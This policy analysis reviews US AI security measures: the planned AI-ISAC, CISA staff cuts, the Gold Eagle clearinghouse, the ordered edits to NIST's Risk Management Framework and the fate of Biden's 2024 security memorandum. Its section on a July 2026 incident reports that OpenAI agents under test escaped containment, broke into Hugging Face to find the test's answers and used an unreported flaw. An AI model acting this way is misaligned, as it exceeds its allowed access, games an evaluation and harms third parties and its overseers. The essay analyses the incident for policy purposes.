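The AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC) is the most ambitious of these. ISACs let companies in one industry warn each other and the government about threats, and water, finance and healthcare each have one. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the AI-ISAC would be the first for a technology rather than a sector. A bank could then learn about an attack method that had just worked on a hospital's AI system, which the separate finance and healthcare centers might not pass on.

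In February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of DHS, described the planned centre as "a pre-decisional memo right now" and knew of no launch date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). He said officials wanted to avoid duplicating the work of private groups. The industry had raised the same concern much earlier. IT-ISAC, the centre for information technology companies, responded to the plan with *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, which advised sharing that information through existing centres. An organisation separate from the DHS centre has used the name AI-ISAC since autumn 2025, when it announced its launch in *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025).

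Companies also need legal protection before they will share information about attacks. A firm that tells its competitors and the government that it was hacked may face lawsuits or regulatory action. DHS used to run a council on critical infrastructure that protected its members from such liability, but its replacement doesn't, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. A separate law from 2015 protects companies that share information about cyber threats. In July 2026, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, by the law firm K&L Gates, gave the law's expiry date as 30 September. By 12 November the date had moved to December, according to a Reuters story in CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. A company deciding whether to join a permanent centre can't rely on protection that Congress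 extends by a few months at a time.

DHS has done better on guidance. In May 2026 CISA, the National Security Agency and their counterparts in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand called for the "careful adoption" of AI agents, according to TechTarget's *News brief*. They advised organisations not to give agents broad access to critical systems, and they listed "behavioral misalignment" among the dangers. The White House had wanted a "try-first" culture for AI across American industry in its plan. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, but a manager following one would probably act differently from a manager following the other.

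On 16 October CISA, the National Security Agency and the renamed CAISI published voluntary joint guidance on keeping AI agents contained during tests. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) called it the government's most detailed advice on the subject. On 30 November, less than 17 months after the plan's brief warning about cyber offence, CISA issued an alert about people who use language models to automate parts of a cyberattack. The agency had responded to "numerous incidents" in federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure, but didn't say how many, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. CISA said the attackers' methods and targets hadn't changed, but AI let them work faster and on a larger scale.

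Whether that alert carries out the plan depends on what the White House meant by "AI-specific vulnerabilities and threats". The phrase could mean only threats to AI systems, which would fit the surrounding paragraphs, but Cybersecurity Dive took it to include hackers who use AI in their attacks. DHS has been fairly active if the phrase includes such attacks. It has done less if the phrase covers only threats to AI systems, because its guidance since the spring of 2026 has mostly concerned threats from AI.

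The plan for sharing vulnerabilities changed in a similar way. In 2025 the White House wanted federal agencies to tell companies about known weaknesses in AI systems, but in July 2026 it launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for weaknesses that AI systems find in ordinary software. Trump had ordered it the month before in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Officials feared that criminals would use new AI models to find flaws in the software of banks, hospitals and energy networks, according to The Straits Times' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*.

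Through Gold Eagle, officials and companies check the flaws that AI models report, remove duplicates, and help get repairs to the people who run the software. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that Gold Eagle sends out its findings through VINCE, the platform that CISA already used to disclose vulnerabilities, which follows the plan's advice to use existing channels. Participation is voluntary. The White House (2026) said that the government was using its "existing authorities and resources", so the project apparently came with no new money. Gold Eagle was not set up to handle flaws like a hidden backdoor in a chatbot, though officials could report one through the same platform.

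Less public information is available about the actions for the government's own systems. The White House asked the Pentagon to "continue to refine" its Responsible AI frameworks and toolkits, openly keeping both the earlier work and its name. The intelligence agencies were to publish a common standard on AI assurance. The action on Executive Order 14306 also concerns work already under way. Trump had signed that order, whose title begins "Sustaining Select Efforts", seven weeks before the plan came out. I have not checked whether the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies have produced new documents since the plan's release.

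CISA's playbooks are step-by-step procedures for handling a cyber incident. CyberScoop described them as guidance for industry, and the White House also wanted federal agencies to update their own playbooks to match. It asked CISA to require agencies' security chiefs to consult their chief AI officers, privacy officials and CAISI. This is sensible because a security chief may know how to isolate a server but not how to tell whether a model's odd answers are a sign of tampering.

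The nearest thing to it so far is a working group on AI security governance, set up by the council of federal security chiefs. Michael Duffy, the acting federal chief information security officer, announced the group on 14 October, according to MeriTalk's *Federal CISO*. It is to write a framework for governing AI systems and for making faster decisions with them. The council is also preparing its second government-wide incident response exercise. Duffy said, "I am not waiting on something catastrophic," which is blunter than the plan's wording on pages 18 and 19.

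### The state of CISA

Much of this work falls to CISA, which the same administration has cut. By June 2026, more than a thousand people had left the agency, including many of its key experts in fields such as AI security, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Andersen nevertheless insisted that it was ready for a leading role. An industry source told Axios, in *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), that CISA's staff no longer seemed free to work with companies as they once had. Other sources said that the agency had played a secondary role in the response to Anthropic's Mythos and similar models.

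The White House then left CISA out of public discussions of the AI task force it set up in the autumn. Experts told Geller (2026) that the task force might struggle to work with critical infrastructure operators without the agency.

It is unclear how much of the delay the cuts explain. Andersen gave a different reason for the slow progress on the AI-ISAC, and several of the critics are anonymous. CISA has kept issuing guidance and alerts, which a few people can write. Setting up a new centre requires negotiating with hundreds of companies, the kind of work that would suffer most when experienced staff leave. The cuts could still explain some of the delay, since the product that needed the most contact with industry is the one that hasn't appeared.

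### A test: the intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a hacking test on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, with some of their safeguards deliberately switched off. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion in mid-July. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible, according to MeriTalk's *Hugging Face Hack Signals New Cyber Reality, FedRAMP Director Says*. OpenAI later blamed a systemic failure of alignment and security, as Otto (2026) reported in *OpenAI*.

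Almost everything on pages 18 and 19 of the plan assumes that a hostile person attacks somebody's AI system. In the Hugging Face incident, the AI system was the attacker, and its operators had not asked it to access Hugging Face. Only the words "if systems fail" apply, because OpenAI's containment failed. They apply imperfectly, since the White House was concerned with critical services and AI is not officially a critical infrastructure sector in the United States. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August report that urged the government to make it one, with CISA in the lead.

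The AI-ISAC would have been the most useful of the eight actions if it had existed. In the days before OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face could have described the intrusion to the other members, and someone at OpenAI might have recognised it. But the centre couldn't have prevented the break-in, because its members can only share what they have noticed.

The actions on vulnerabilities would have helped less. The agents exploited at least one previously unknown flaw, and a federal agency can't warn companies about a flaw it doesn't know about. Gold Eagle is a clearinghouse for flaws that AI discovers, as OpenAI's models did here, but it needs a person to report them, and the agents used the flaw without reporting it.

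The Pentagon's toolkits and the intelligence standard don't apply to a private company's laboratory, and the revised playbooks would have mattered only if the agents had entered a federal network. Such a breach is a realistic possibility. In *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (DiMolfetta, 2026), former officials and security experts say that old systems, contractors and the agencies' own use of AI could open similar paths into the government. Officials published their detailed advice on containing agents in October, three months too late for this case.

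The incident does show how NIST's action on response teams could be useful. Hugging Face detected and contained the breach before OpenAI contacted it, but its staff had trouble working out what had happened. The leading Western commercial models refused to help reconstruct the attack because their safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating a break-in from someone planning one. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026), the company ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines to go through more than 17,000 logged events, although the White House wanted American open-weight models to set the world's standards. Responders would not have to improvise if a fly-away kit included a capable model they could run themselves.

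One existing channel would have covered the case. On 14 January 2025, six days before Trump took office, CISA (2025) published a playbook for companies that want to share information about incidents and vulnerabilities involving AI systems. It sets out what protection the information receives and what CISA does with it. The public accounts describe a response by Hugging Face and OpenAI themselves, and neither Help Net Security nor MeriTalk mentions that the companies used this playbook or any other federal mechanism. The companies may have contacted CISA privately, so this is only weak evidence that the channel failed.

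None of the eight actions would have obliged OpenAI to report the escape. They rely on companies to share what they know voluntarily. In other cases that came to light afterwards, AI companies often disclosed their agents' break-ins weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to CNA. By contrast, the EU's Code of Practice gives its signatories a few days to report an incident once they know of it. In the United States, two members of Congress responded on 23 July with a bill on shutting down dangerous systems. Officials later began to work on reporting, and on 12 November Emil Michael, the vice chair of the AI task force, told its members about progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents.

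## The American plan: the order to edit the NIST Risk Management Framework

Most of the American plan's actions on risk add something, such as a test, a research programme or a rule for people who buy DNA. On page 4, however, the White House tells the Commerce Department to have NIST revise its AI Risk Management Framework and "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". These references don't concern weapons or cyberattacks, but the Framework is NIST's general guidance on managing AI risks, so the edit could still change what that guidance covers.

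### An order about speech

The order is the first of three actions under the heading "Ensure that Frontier AI Protects Free Speech and American Values". The passage on weapons and cyberattacks comes 18 pages later. The White House argues that AI will shape how Americans learn, work and follow the news, so developers should build it with freedom of expression in mind and government policy should not interfere. The harm it describes is a loss of free speech, which the government could cause.

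The White House doesn't explain how any of the three subjects threatens speech, and it gives NIST no deadline. Climate change has the least to do with the heading. In the plan's introduction, the White House promises to reject "radical climate dogma", but it is talking there about supplying energy to data centres.

### What the Framework is

Congress asked for the Framework in a 2020 law, and NIST released it on 26 January 2023. More than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government helped write it over 18 months, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. It is for organisations of any size or industry that design, develop, deploy or use AI. AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* lists it as applying mainly to the private sector.

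NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is voluntary. It defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how bad it would be, but leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. NIST admits that using the Framework won't by itself give a company the right incentives.

The advice falls into four functions. A water company that wants AI to set its chlorine doses could apply them like this:

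- **Govern.** Managers decide who answers for the system, how much risk the company will accept, and how staff should report problems.
- **Map.** Staff write down where the system will work, what it is for and whom it could hurt. They then decide whether to go ahead at all.
- **Measure.** They test the system before using it and regularly afterwards, and record any risks that they can't measure.
- **Manage.** They deal with the worst risks first, plan for incidents, and keep a way to switch the system off.

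NIST divides each function into numbered categories and subcategories. It says they are not a checklist, though the numbering makes them easy to use as one.

### Looking for the three subjects

The White House's footnote to the order cites only version 1.0 of the Framework. A later notice on NIST's web page *Executive Summary* (2023) also describes the order as applying to version 1.0. Two of the three subjects don't appear by name in that version.

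| Subject | Version 1.0 (2023) | Generative AI Profile (2024), pages 1 to 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | The word doesn't appear in the text | Pages 4, 10, 27, 28 and 40 |
| Diversity, equity and inclusion | By name on pages 23 and 35; related passages on diverse teams and fairness | Not by name; related passages on bias and diverse teams |
| Climate change | Not by name; a few lines on environmental impact | Not by name; passages on energy use and carbon emissions |

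The first of the two passages on diversity, equity and inclusion, the category heading GOVERN 3, calls for "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes" to have priority in managing AI risks. The second, in an appendix, lists experts in diversity, equity and inclusion among the people who might help design an AI system. A literal edit would remove about 30 words from a 42-page document.

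A broader edit would affect much more of the framework. Fairness, "with harmful bias managed", is one of NIST's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and has its own section. NIST also recommends diverse teams in several places, because people with different backgrounds notice different problems, which helps an organisation identify "existing and emergent risks". In the introduction to its plan, the White House says the country should monitor for similar risks, "emerging and unforeseen risks".

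The three forbidden subjects are more prominent in a companion document that the order doesn't mention. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), known as the Generative AI Profile, applies the four functions to systems that produce text, images and other content. It describes 12 risks and suggests actions against them. Three of the risks are close to those subjects: information integrity, harmful bias or homogenisation, and environmental impacts. On environmental impacts, NIST cites an estimate that training one large language model can emit as much carbon as 300 return flights between San Francisco and New York.

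The White House may have meant the Framework and its related documents but cited only the best known. If it meant only version 1.0, there are no references to misinformation or climate change for NIST to remove. Either way, the order seems to be based on only a general idea of what the Framework contains.

### The sentence on catastrophic risk

Version 1.0 contains the phrase "catastrophic risks", which appears in none of the three 2025 plans. On page 8, NIST gives three examples of unacceptable risk: significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already happening, or "catastrophic risks are present". In such cases, "development and deployment should cease in a safe manner" until the organisation can manage the risks well enough.

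The order does not call for changes to this sentence. The White House's plan for winning the AI race therefore cites, in a footnote, a government document that advises developers to stop in some circumstances.

The third example, catastrophic risk, is stricter than the other two because it can apply years before anything goes wrong, while they require harm to be close or under way. Read literally, the sentence would apply to a developer that believed its model could help someone cause an epidemic and had no adequate safeguards. NIST doesn't say whether a user or the system would cause the harm, so the advice covers misuse, misalignment and accidents.

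The sentence is still weak protection. NIST doesn't define "catastrophic", and the developer judges whether the risk is present. "Should" makes the sentence advice, so a company that ignores it breaks no NIST rule. There is also no evidence that the White House kept the sentence on purpose. Its drafters were looking for other subjects and may not have read page 8, where the sentence appears.

The word "catastrophic" had already begun to disappear under Biden. In the 2024 Profile, NIST repeats the list of unacceptable risks but replaces "catastrophic risks are present" with "large-scale risks could occur". Ministers had made a similar change in Seoul two months earlier, when they wrote of "severe" risks. Neither change weakened the substance. In the Profile, "could occur" is a lower threshold than "are present", and the next suggested action is to plan how to halt the development or deployment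 of a system that poses such a risk.

The Profile also covers the main dangers on page 22 of the American plan. The first risk it lists is easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and another is cyberattacks. NIST was cautious in its claims about weapons. Studies available in 2024 had found that language models helped would-be attackers little more than a search engine did, and NIST noted that an attacker would still need expertise and materials. It deliberately left out "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems, so the Profile was already narrower than the Bletchley Declaration's paragraph on frontier AI.

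### What careless editing could remove

The order doesn't mention catastrophic risk, but some of the framework's passages closest to the subjects NIST must remove are useful for managing that risk. Whether those passages remain depends on how NIST edits the framework.

For example, the GOVERN 3 heading covers two subcategories. The first calls for diverse teams, and the second asks organisations to define people's roles in the "oversight of AI systems". In the Profile, the actions under the second include independent evaluations and an exercise to anticipate threats, both of which NIST links to weapons. Changing only the heading would leave all this in place. Deleting the whole category would remove the advice on human oversight along with the call for diverse teams.

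The Profile's entry on bias also covers homogenisation, which includes the danger that many products rely on the same underlying model. That model is then a "single point of failure", because a fault in it can appear in all the products at once. The White House's section on incidents includes no plan for that kind of failure in power or water companies. If NIST deleted the entry because of the word "bias", the Profile would lose one of its clearest descriptions of how an ordinary fault could become a very large one.

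A third example is a line on page 40 that suggests organisations check a system's output for "potential misinformation" and for content related to weapons. Deleting the whole line, rather than just the phrase about misinformation, would also remove the weapons check.

An editor who knows the subject could easily avoid all of this by keeping the useful parts and changing the labels. The danger is greater if officials search for words and cut whatever surrounds them, or if NIST's staff, for fear of criticism, remove more than the order requires.

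### Disinformation and the Bletchley list

The concerns named at Bletchley included cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. The White House keeps the first two in its plan (page 22), but orders the removal of references to misinformation, which is close to the third, from the NIST framework (page 4).

Whether the order covers disinformation is a close question only because NIST distinguishes it from misinformation in the Profile. Misinformation is false content produced or spread unintentionally, for instance because a chatbot made it up. Disinformation is false content spread to deceive or harm. An editor who read the order literally would delete references to misinformation and keep those to disinformation, which worried the Bletchley signatories. But many people use "misinformation" for both, so NIST would probably treat both as covered.

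The same list of actions includes CAISI's tests of Chinese models for propaganda and censorship, so officials still want to know whether an AI system misleads its users when a rival state might be responsible. They also worry about forged recordings in court, as the section "Combat Synthetic Media in the Legal System" shows. The White House is still concerned about false content when there is an adversary or a forger to blame, much as it attributes the weapons risk to adversaries on page 22.

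Other governments have chosen different risks to cover. The Paris signatories promised to address information integrity but not weapons, while the EU's Code of Practice covers both manipulation and weapons.

Removing the references to misinformation probably matters little for catastrophic risk in the strict sense. The Profile's most concrete example of harm from false content is a fake picture of an explosion at the Pentagon, which briefly pushed down share prices. False information could make a real disaster deadlier, for example by persuading people to ignore a warning in an epidemic, but it would seldom be the main cause of mass deaths.

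American guidance would still cover more than security risks under the order. Even if NIST deleted all three entries related to the order from the Profile, nine would remain, including those on privacy, copyright and sexual images made without consent.

### Neutrality and interference

The White House defends the order only in general terms. It wants AI that "objectively reflects truth rather than social engineering agendas", and policy that doesn't interfere with free speech. A supporter could argue more specifically that people disagree about what counts as misinformation, and that when a federal agency urges companies to look for it, the companies may suppress lawful opinions to stay on good terms with the government. The Profile does suggest tools that identify "patterns associated with misinformation or manipulation".

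Supporters of the order could cite NIST's own text, which acknowledges that fairness is hard to define because ideas of it vary between cultures. They could argue that a technical agency should measure what can be measured and leave contested values to elected politicians.

A critic can answer that much of this guidance concerns errors, whatever anyone's politics. NIST distinguishes three kinds of bias and says all of them can occur without prejudice. One is statistical bias, which can arise when engineers train a system on data that doesn't represent the people who will use it. A medical system that works worse for some patients is faulty. The Profile gives the similar example of a language model that performs less well in certain languages or dialects. An agency that wants models to pursue "objective truth" also has a reason to measure how often chatbots spread falsehoods by accident.

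The White House's condition for buying language models is that they be free of "top-down ideological bias". To enforce it, officials need a way to test whether a model's answers are slanted, which is the same kind of problem as measuring unfairness between groups.

The other criticism is that the White House decided some of the changes before any open process began. NIST had promised to update the Framework regularly through an "open, transparent process" in which everyone with an interest could contribute. Companies and foreign governments use NIST's guidance partly because they see it as the work of engineers, and they may trust it less if they think politicians choose its subjects.

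Political instructions to NIST are not new. Congress ordered the Framework, and Biden ordered the Profile in Executive Order 14110. Defenders of the 2025 order can fairly say that an elected president may set an agency's priorities. But Congress and Biden told NIST to write about a subject and left the contents to a public process, while the 2025 order tells it which subjects to leave out. If a president can order NIST to delete three subjects, he can also order it to delete catastrophic risk. The sentence about it on page 8 is protected only by the fact that nobody has objected to it, and Trump has already called warnings about AI a "hoax".

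### A revision without a draft

By August 2026, thirteen months after the order, NIST had announced a revision but had apparently not published it. A notice on its Executive Summary page described a revised version as "in progress" and repeated the White House's instruction. NIST's main page on the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, had a similar line in June but listed no draft or consultation. In July, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) still had the GOVERN 3 heading, which refers to diversity, equity and inclusion.

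Deleting 30 words would take little time, so NIST is either planning a larger rewrite or in no hurry. Under its numbering system, a minor revision would become version 1.1 and a major one 2.0. NIST had already promised a review with formal input from the AI community by 2028, and it may be combining that review with the ordered edits.

Meanwhile NIST has kept building on the old text. On 7 April 2026 it released a concept note for a new profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, which will guide operators towards specific ways of managing risk. The guidance is voluntary, so power and water companies won't have to monitor their AI systems, but they could use it to learn what to look for. In June, NIST's main page still offered the Generative AI Profile, 17 months after Trump revoked the order behind it. In May, a national contact point, presumably the American one, added the Framework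 to an international catalogue of AI policies (OECD, *NIST AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026).

Laws and contracts that refer to the Framework have therefore not had to change yet. When NIST publishes a new version, it will change the meaning of those that refer to the current version, but not of those that name version 1.0. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, pointed companies to the latest version of the Framework, and a Texas law of 2025 refers to the most recent version of the Generative AI Profile. Colorado's act was mainly about discrimination by AI systems, so a broad edit would remove the advice on fairness from the guidance its legislators had relied on.

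## What the American plan carried over from the 2024 security memorandum

On 24 October 2024, nine months before the American plan came out, Joe Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI, also known as NSM-25. He told federal agencies to test frontier models for weapons hazards, improve the screening of DNA orders, help AI companies resist theft and support research on how models work. All four tasks reappear in the plan in some form. The White House named NIST's Framework when it told the agency to edit it, but it never mentioned the memorandum, which overlaps far more with the plan's risk passages.

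### A president's order to his own agencies

Biden had called for the memorandum a year earlier, in Executive Order 14110. The memorandum is nearly 40 pages long, according to *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, a guide from the think tank CSIS. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called it the country's "first-ever strategy for harnessing the power and managing the risks of AI" in national security, SecurityWeek reported.

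A memorandum of this kind binds the executive branch for as long as presidents leave it in place. Congress doesn't vote on it. Nobody outside government can sue to enforce it, because Biden wrote in the last section that it creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity". Agencies had to pay for the work out of whatever Congress gave them. The memorandum was still firmer than the plan, because Biden wrote "shall" and set deadlines for many of the tasks.

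Biden signed the memorandum only 88 days before he left office. Just two deadlines in the published text fell within that period, both for setting up committees, and the rest was left to officials working for Donald Trump. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview with the plan's main drafter, the interviewer mentions former Biden officials who wished they had paid more attention to how much time they had left. Shaw (2025), in *The National Security Memo on AI*, pointed out that Trump could rescind the memorandum on his first day. Trump revoked Order 14110 that day but left the memorandum in place.

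### What the testers had to look for

In his *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Biden gave the main testing job to the Commerce Department's AI Safety Institute, which became CAISI. The institute was to lead voluntary, unclassified tests of frontier models before their release, covering "cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, system autonomy, and other risks as appropriate". He assigned nuclear risk to the Department of Energy.

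The list includes system autonomy. Biden didn't define the term, but he then gave the institute 180 days to test at least two unreleased models and listed what to check. Some checks were about weapons and hacking. Others were about whether a model could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior" or automate the development and deployment of other models with such dangerous abilities.

Those last two checks could cover misuse as well as misalignment. If a criminal uses an agent to attack a victim, the agent's behaviour can be both autonomous and malicious even though a person is to blame. But Biden also defined AI safety as reducing harm from the "failures, accidents, and unintended behavior of AI models" as well as from malicious use, and he wrote in the opening section that harm could occur "even without malicious intent". He therefore attributed the danger to both users and systems, as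 the Bletchley signatories had done.

The 2024 memorandum is vague about the scale of harm. The word "catastrophic" doesn't appear in it, and its strongest phrase about a dangerous model is that someone could use it "to harm public safety significantly". The memorandum and the 2025 American plan differ little in their use of alarming words.

System autonomy was dropped before the plan came out. In June 2025, the Commerce Department gave CAISI "cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" as examples of demonstrable risks. Those are the first three items on Biden's list, in the same order, and system autonomy was the fourth. Someone at Commerce seems to have worked from the old list and left off the item that seemed hardest to demonstrate. Officials could argue in 2025 that autonomy risks were hard to demonstrate, but that argument became much weaker a year later, when OpenAI's agents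 broke into Hugging Face without being asked to.

As well as relying on the institute, Biden gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, 120 days to develop rapid classified tests of whether AI could speed up cyberattacks. The Department of Energy had the same deadline to develop such tests for nuclear and radiological risks. The department's testers were to examine models as they were and, where appropriate, after modifications that might make them more capable, since a thief or a hostile state could make the same changes.

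Under the memorandum, if an agency concluded after a test that a model could significantly harm public safety, the institute had to tell the developer and pass on any recommended fixes. The institute also had to report to the president each year on what it had found, whether it had thought fixes necessary and how well they had worked. The first report was due on 21 July 2025, two days before the White House published its plan, which does not ask for such reports. The report would have gone to the president, so the lack of a public copy doesn't show that nobody wrote one.

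### Biology, theft and talent

The memorandum's instructions on biology mostly concerned tools and information. Agencies had to support better algorithms for screening DNA orders, and ways to screen whole streams of orders from "cloud labs", where customers run experiments remotely. Order 14110 had already required federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen orders, and the memorandum supported that rule.

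In the 2024 memorandum, President Biden also asked the National Science Foundation to bring universities and journals together on voluntary standards for publishing biological and chemical models and data that someone could misuse. The White House's 2025 plan instead calls for researchers to release more scientific datasets. Its safeguard is that one of the disclosure actions covers only "non-sensitive" data.

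The two administrations agree on the need to prevent theft of AI technology. Biden wrote that foreign states "almost certainly aim to obtain" the results of American AI work. He introduced the term "critical technical artifacts" for things, such as a model's weights, that would make it much cheaper to recreate or use a powerful system. Theft is relevant to catastrophic risk because a thief who has the weights can remove the safeguards. Biden told intelligence officials to find the weak points in the AI supply chain, and told the committee that reviews foreign investment to consider whether a deal would expose secrets. The 2025 plan covers the subject in one action, which calls for the Pentagon, Homeland Security, CAISI and the intelligence agencies to help leading developers resist hackers and "insider threats".

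The memorandum and the plan differ more on recruitment and training. Biden's memorandum declared that making it easier for highly skilled foreigners to work in American AI "constitutes a national security priority" and told three departments to use every legal power to attract them. Trump's plan calls for federal agencies to recruit leading AI researchers but doesn't mention visas. In CNAS's commentary on the plan, Sam Howell wrote that Biden's programmes had mostly trained people to build advanced models and chips, while Trump's seemed aimed at people who would use AI in their work. That may suit the economy, but a testing centre needs people who could build the models.

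### The uses the government ruled out

The memorandum had a companion text, the Biden White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which is separate from NIST's Framework. The companion text set rules for the government's own use of AI in military, intelligence and other national security systems, and prohibited nine uses. Officials could not, for example, track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, or let AI estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained staff in charge.

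The last prohibition matters most for catastrophic risk. It barred agencies from removing the "human 'in the loop'" from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The danger here comes from a government delegating too much to a machine, not from a terrorist or a company's model.

A tier of "high-impact" uses came below the prohibitions. Two of these also relate to very large harms: AI that helps to design or handle sensitive chemical, biological or nuclear materials, and malicious software that rewrites itself or spreads without human oversight. Before using a high-impact system, an agency had to assess its risks and test it in realistic conditions. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use it, though agencies could grant waivers.

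The rules had a large gap on autonomous weapons, which they left to an existing Pentagon directive. Breaking Defense observed at the time that neither text put significant new restrictions on AI-controlled drones.

### The two texts side by side

The quotations in the "prohibited uses" row come from the memorandum's instruction to write the companion framework and from the plan's passage on the armed forces. "DOC" stands for the Department of Commerce.

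| Subject | Memorandum, October 2024 | Plan, July 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing body | "Commerce, acting through the AI Safety Institute" | "led by CAISI at DOC" | Kept, renamed |
| Hazards tested | "cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons, system autonomy" | "CBRNE and cyber risks" | Changed |
| Role of developers | "voluntary pre- and post-public deployment testing" | "in partnership with frontier AI developers" | Kept |
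| Biological screening | "algorithms for nucleic acid synthesis screening" | "robust nucleic acid sequence screening and customer verification procedures" | Kept, stricter |
| Protection of AI firms' secrets | "protect the United States AI ecosystem against foreign intelligence threats" | "protect AI innovations from security risks" | Kept |
| Interpretability | "may include research on interpretability" | "fundamental advancements in AI interpretability, control, and robustness" | Kept, enlarged |
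| Prohibited uses | "unacceptable levels of risk and that shall be prohibited" | No list, only that "use of AI is secure and reliable" | Dropped |
| International work | "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI development and use around the world" | "counter authoritarian influence" | Changed |

The table marks five of its eight subjects as kept, but that count depends on which subjects it includes. It leaves out skilled immigration, yearly reports to the president and tests for discrimination, all of which the American plan dropped.

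The plan gave more weight to some of the tasks it kept and less to others. Biden's memorandum listed interpretability among the research topics that agencies might pursue, while Trump's plan gave it a section and a programme of its own. On screening, the memorandum called for better software, and the plan promised enforcement. The plan kept the testing orders but dropped their deadlines and the duty to report.

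The Trump White House put nuclear and radiological weapons on CAISI's list of hazards, with help from expert agencies. It also added explosives and left out autonomy. The last row shows that both administrations wanted America to shape the world's rules for AI. Biden wanted the State Department to promote shared safety norms and asked for guidance on dealing with competitors. The Trump White House wants its diplomats to oppose "burdensome regulations" and Chinese influence.

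### What became of the memorandum

The White House writes in the plan's introduction that Trump "rescinded the Biden Administration's dangerous actions on day one". He did not rescind the memorandum that day, and it stayed formally in force for more than sixteen months of his presidency.

Trump ended Biden's memorandum on 5 June 2026 (one later account says 6 June). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework with the nine prohibitions. So when the plan came out in July 2025, agencies were still under Biden's orders to test for system autonomy, and the ban on taking people out of nuclear decisions still applied. The plan's silence on both had no legal effect, though officials may have taken it as a sign of which orders they could safely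 neglect.

The White House explained the change in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), which called the old memorandum "outdated" and blamed it for "ideological mandates" and a dangerous dependence on single vendors. None of these reasons concerned weapons testing. The charge about vendors fits the memorandum's text badly, because Biden had told procurement officials to give inexperienced companies a real chance to compete, so that the government could choose from "a wide range of AI systems". The White House may have been thinking of later events, since the Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic and declared the company a supply-chain risk.

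NSPM-11 is mainly about getting AI into military and intelligence work faster. Trump did not address it to the Commerce Department, and its published text contains no order to test whether frontier models could help people make weapons. But it keeps two other parts of the 2024 memorandum. The security agencies must help willing companies guard their models, including against "malicious distillation attacks", in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one. They must also prioritize research on making AI reliable, robust, "steerable" and controllable. Trump defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed".

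He did not list prohibited uses. Government AI must not censor speech or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance, and the Pentagon had 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. A classified annex and a new policy for national security systems were due by early September. Either could include a rule on nuclear decisions.

EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) accused the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, saw the directive and an executive order signed three days earlier as signs of a "more cautious, custodial stance". Both could be right, since EPIC was writing about how the government uses AI and Klare about its control over the technology.

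That executive order, Order 14409, took over some of the testing. It set up a voluntary framework for assessing what frontier models can do in cyberattacks, according to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026). Intelligence agencies, in practice mainly the NSA, run the framework, and its details are to be classified, according to the show notes of *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, a June 2026 podcast interview on The Cognitive Revolution. The order partly revives Biden's approach, which also gave the NSA classified cyber tests but paired them with unclassified tests at a civilian institute, now called CAISI. CAISI's future is uncertain, according to the same notes.

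### What the drafter says he was doing

Three people signed the plan, but Dean Ball, then an adviser at OSTP, did most of the writing. "I personally held the pen," he told Statecraft soon after he left government in 2025. When agencies' comments on his drafts conflicted, he decided between them. He described the plan as a replacement for Order 14110, though "more of a report" than an order. He did not say it replaced the memorandum, which fits with the memorandum remaining legally in force.

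Ball's account shows one way older concerns could have entered the text. The agencies that commented also had tasks under Biden's memorandum, and some of their career staff had stayed after he left. Ball complained about the power of such staff, who would send him a recommendation with hardly any background and give him two hours to approve it. But he didn't say that any risk passage came from them, and he made the final decisions on most of the drafting.

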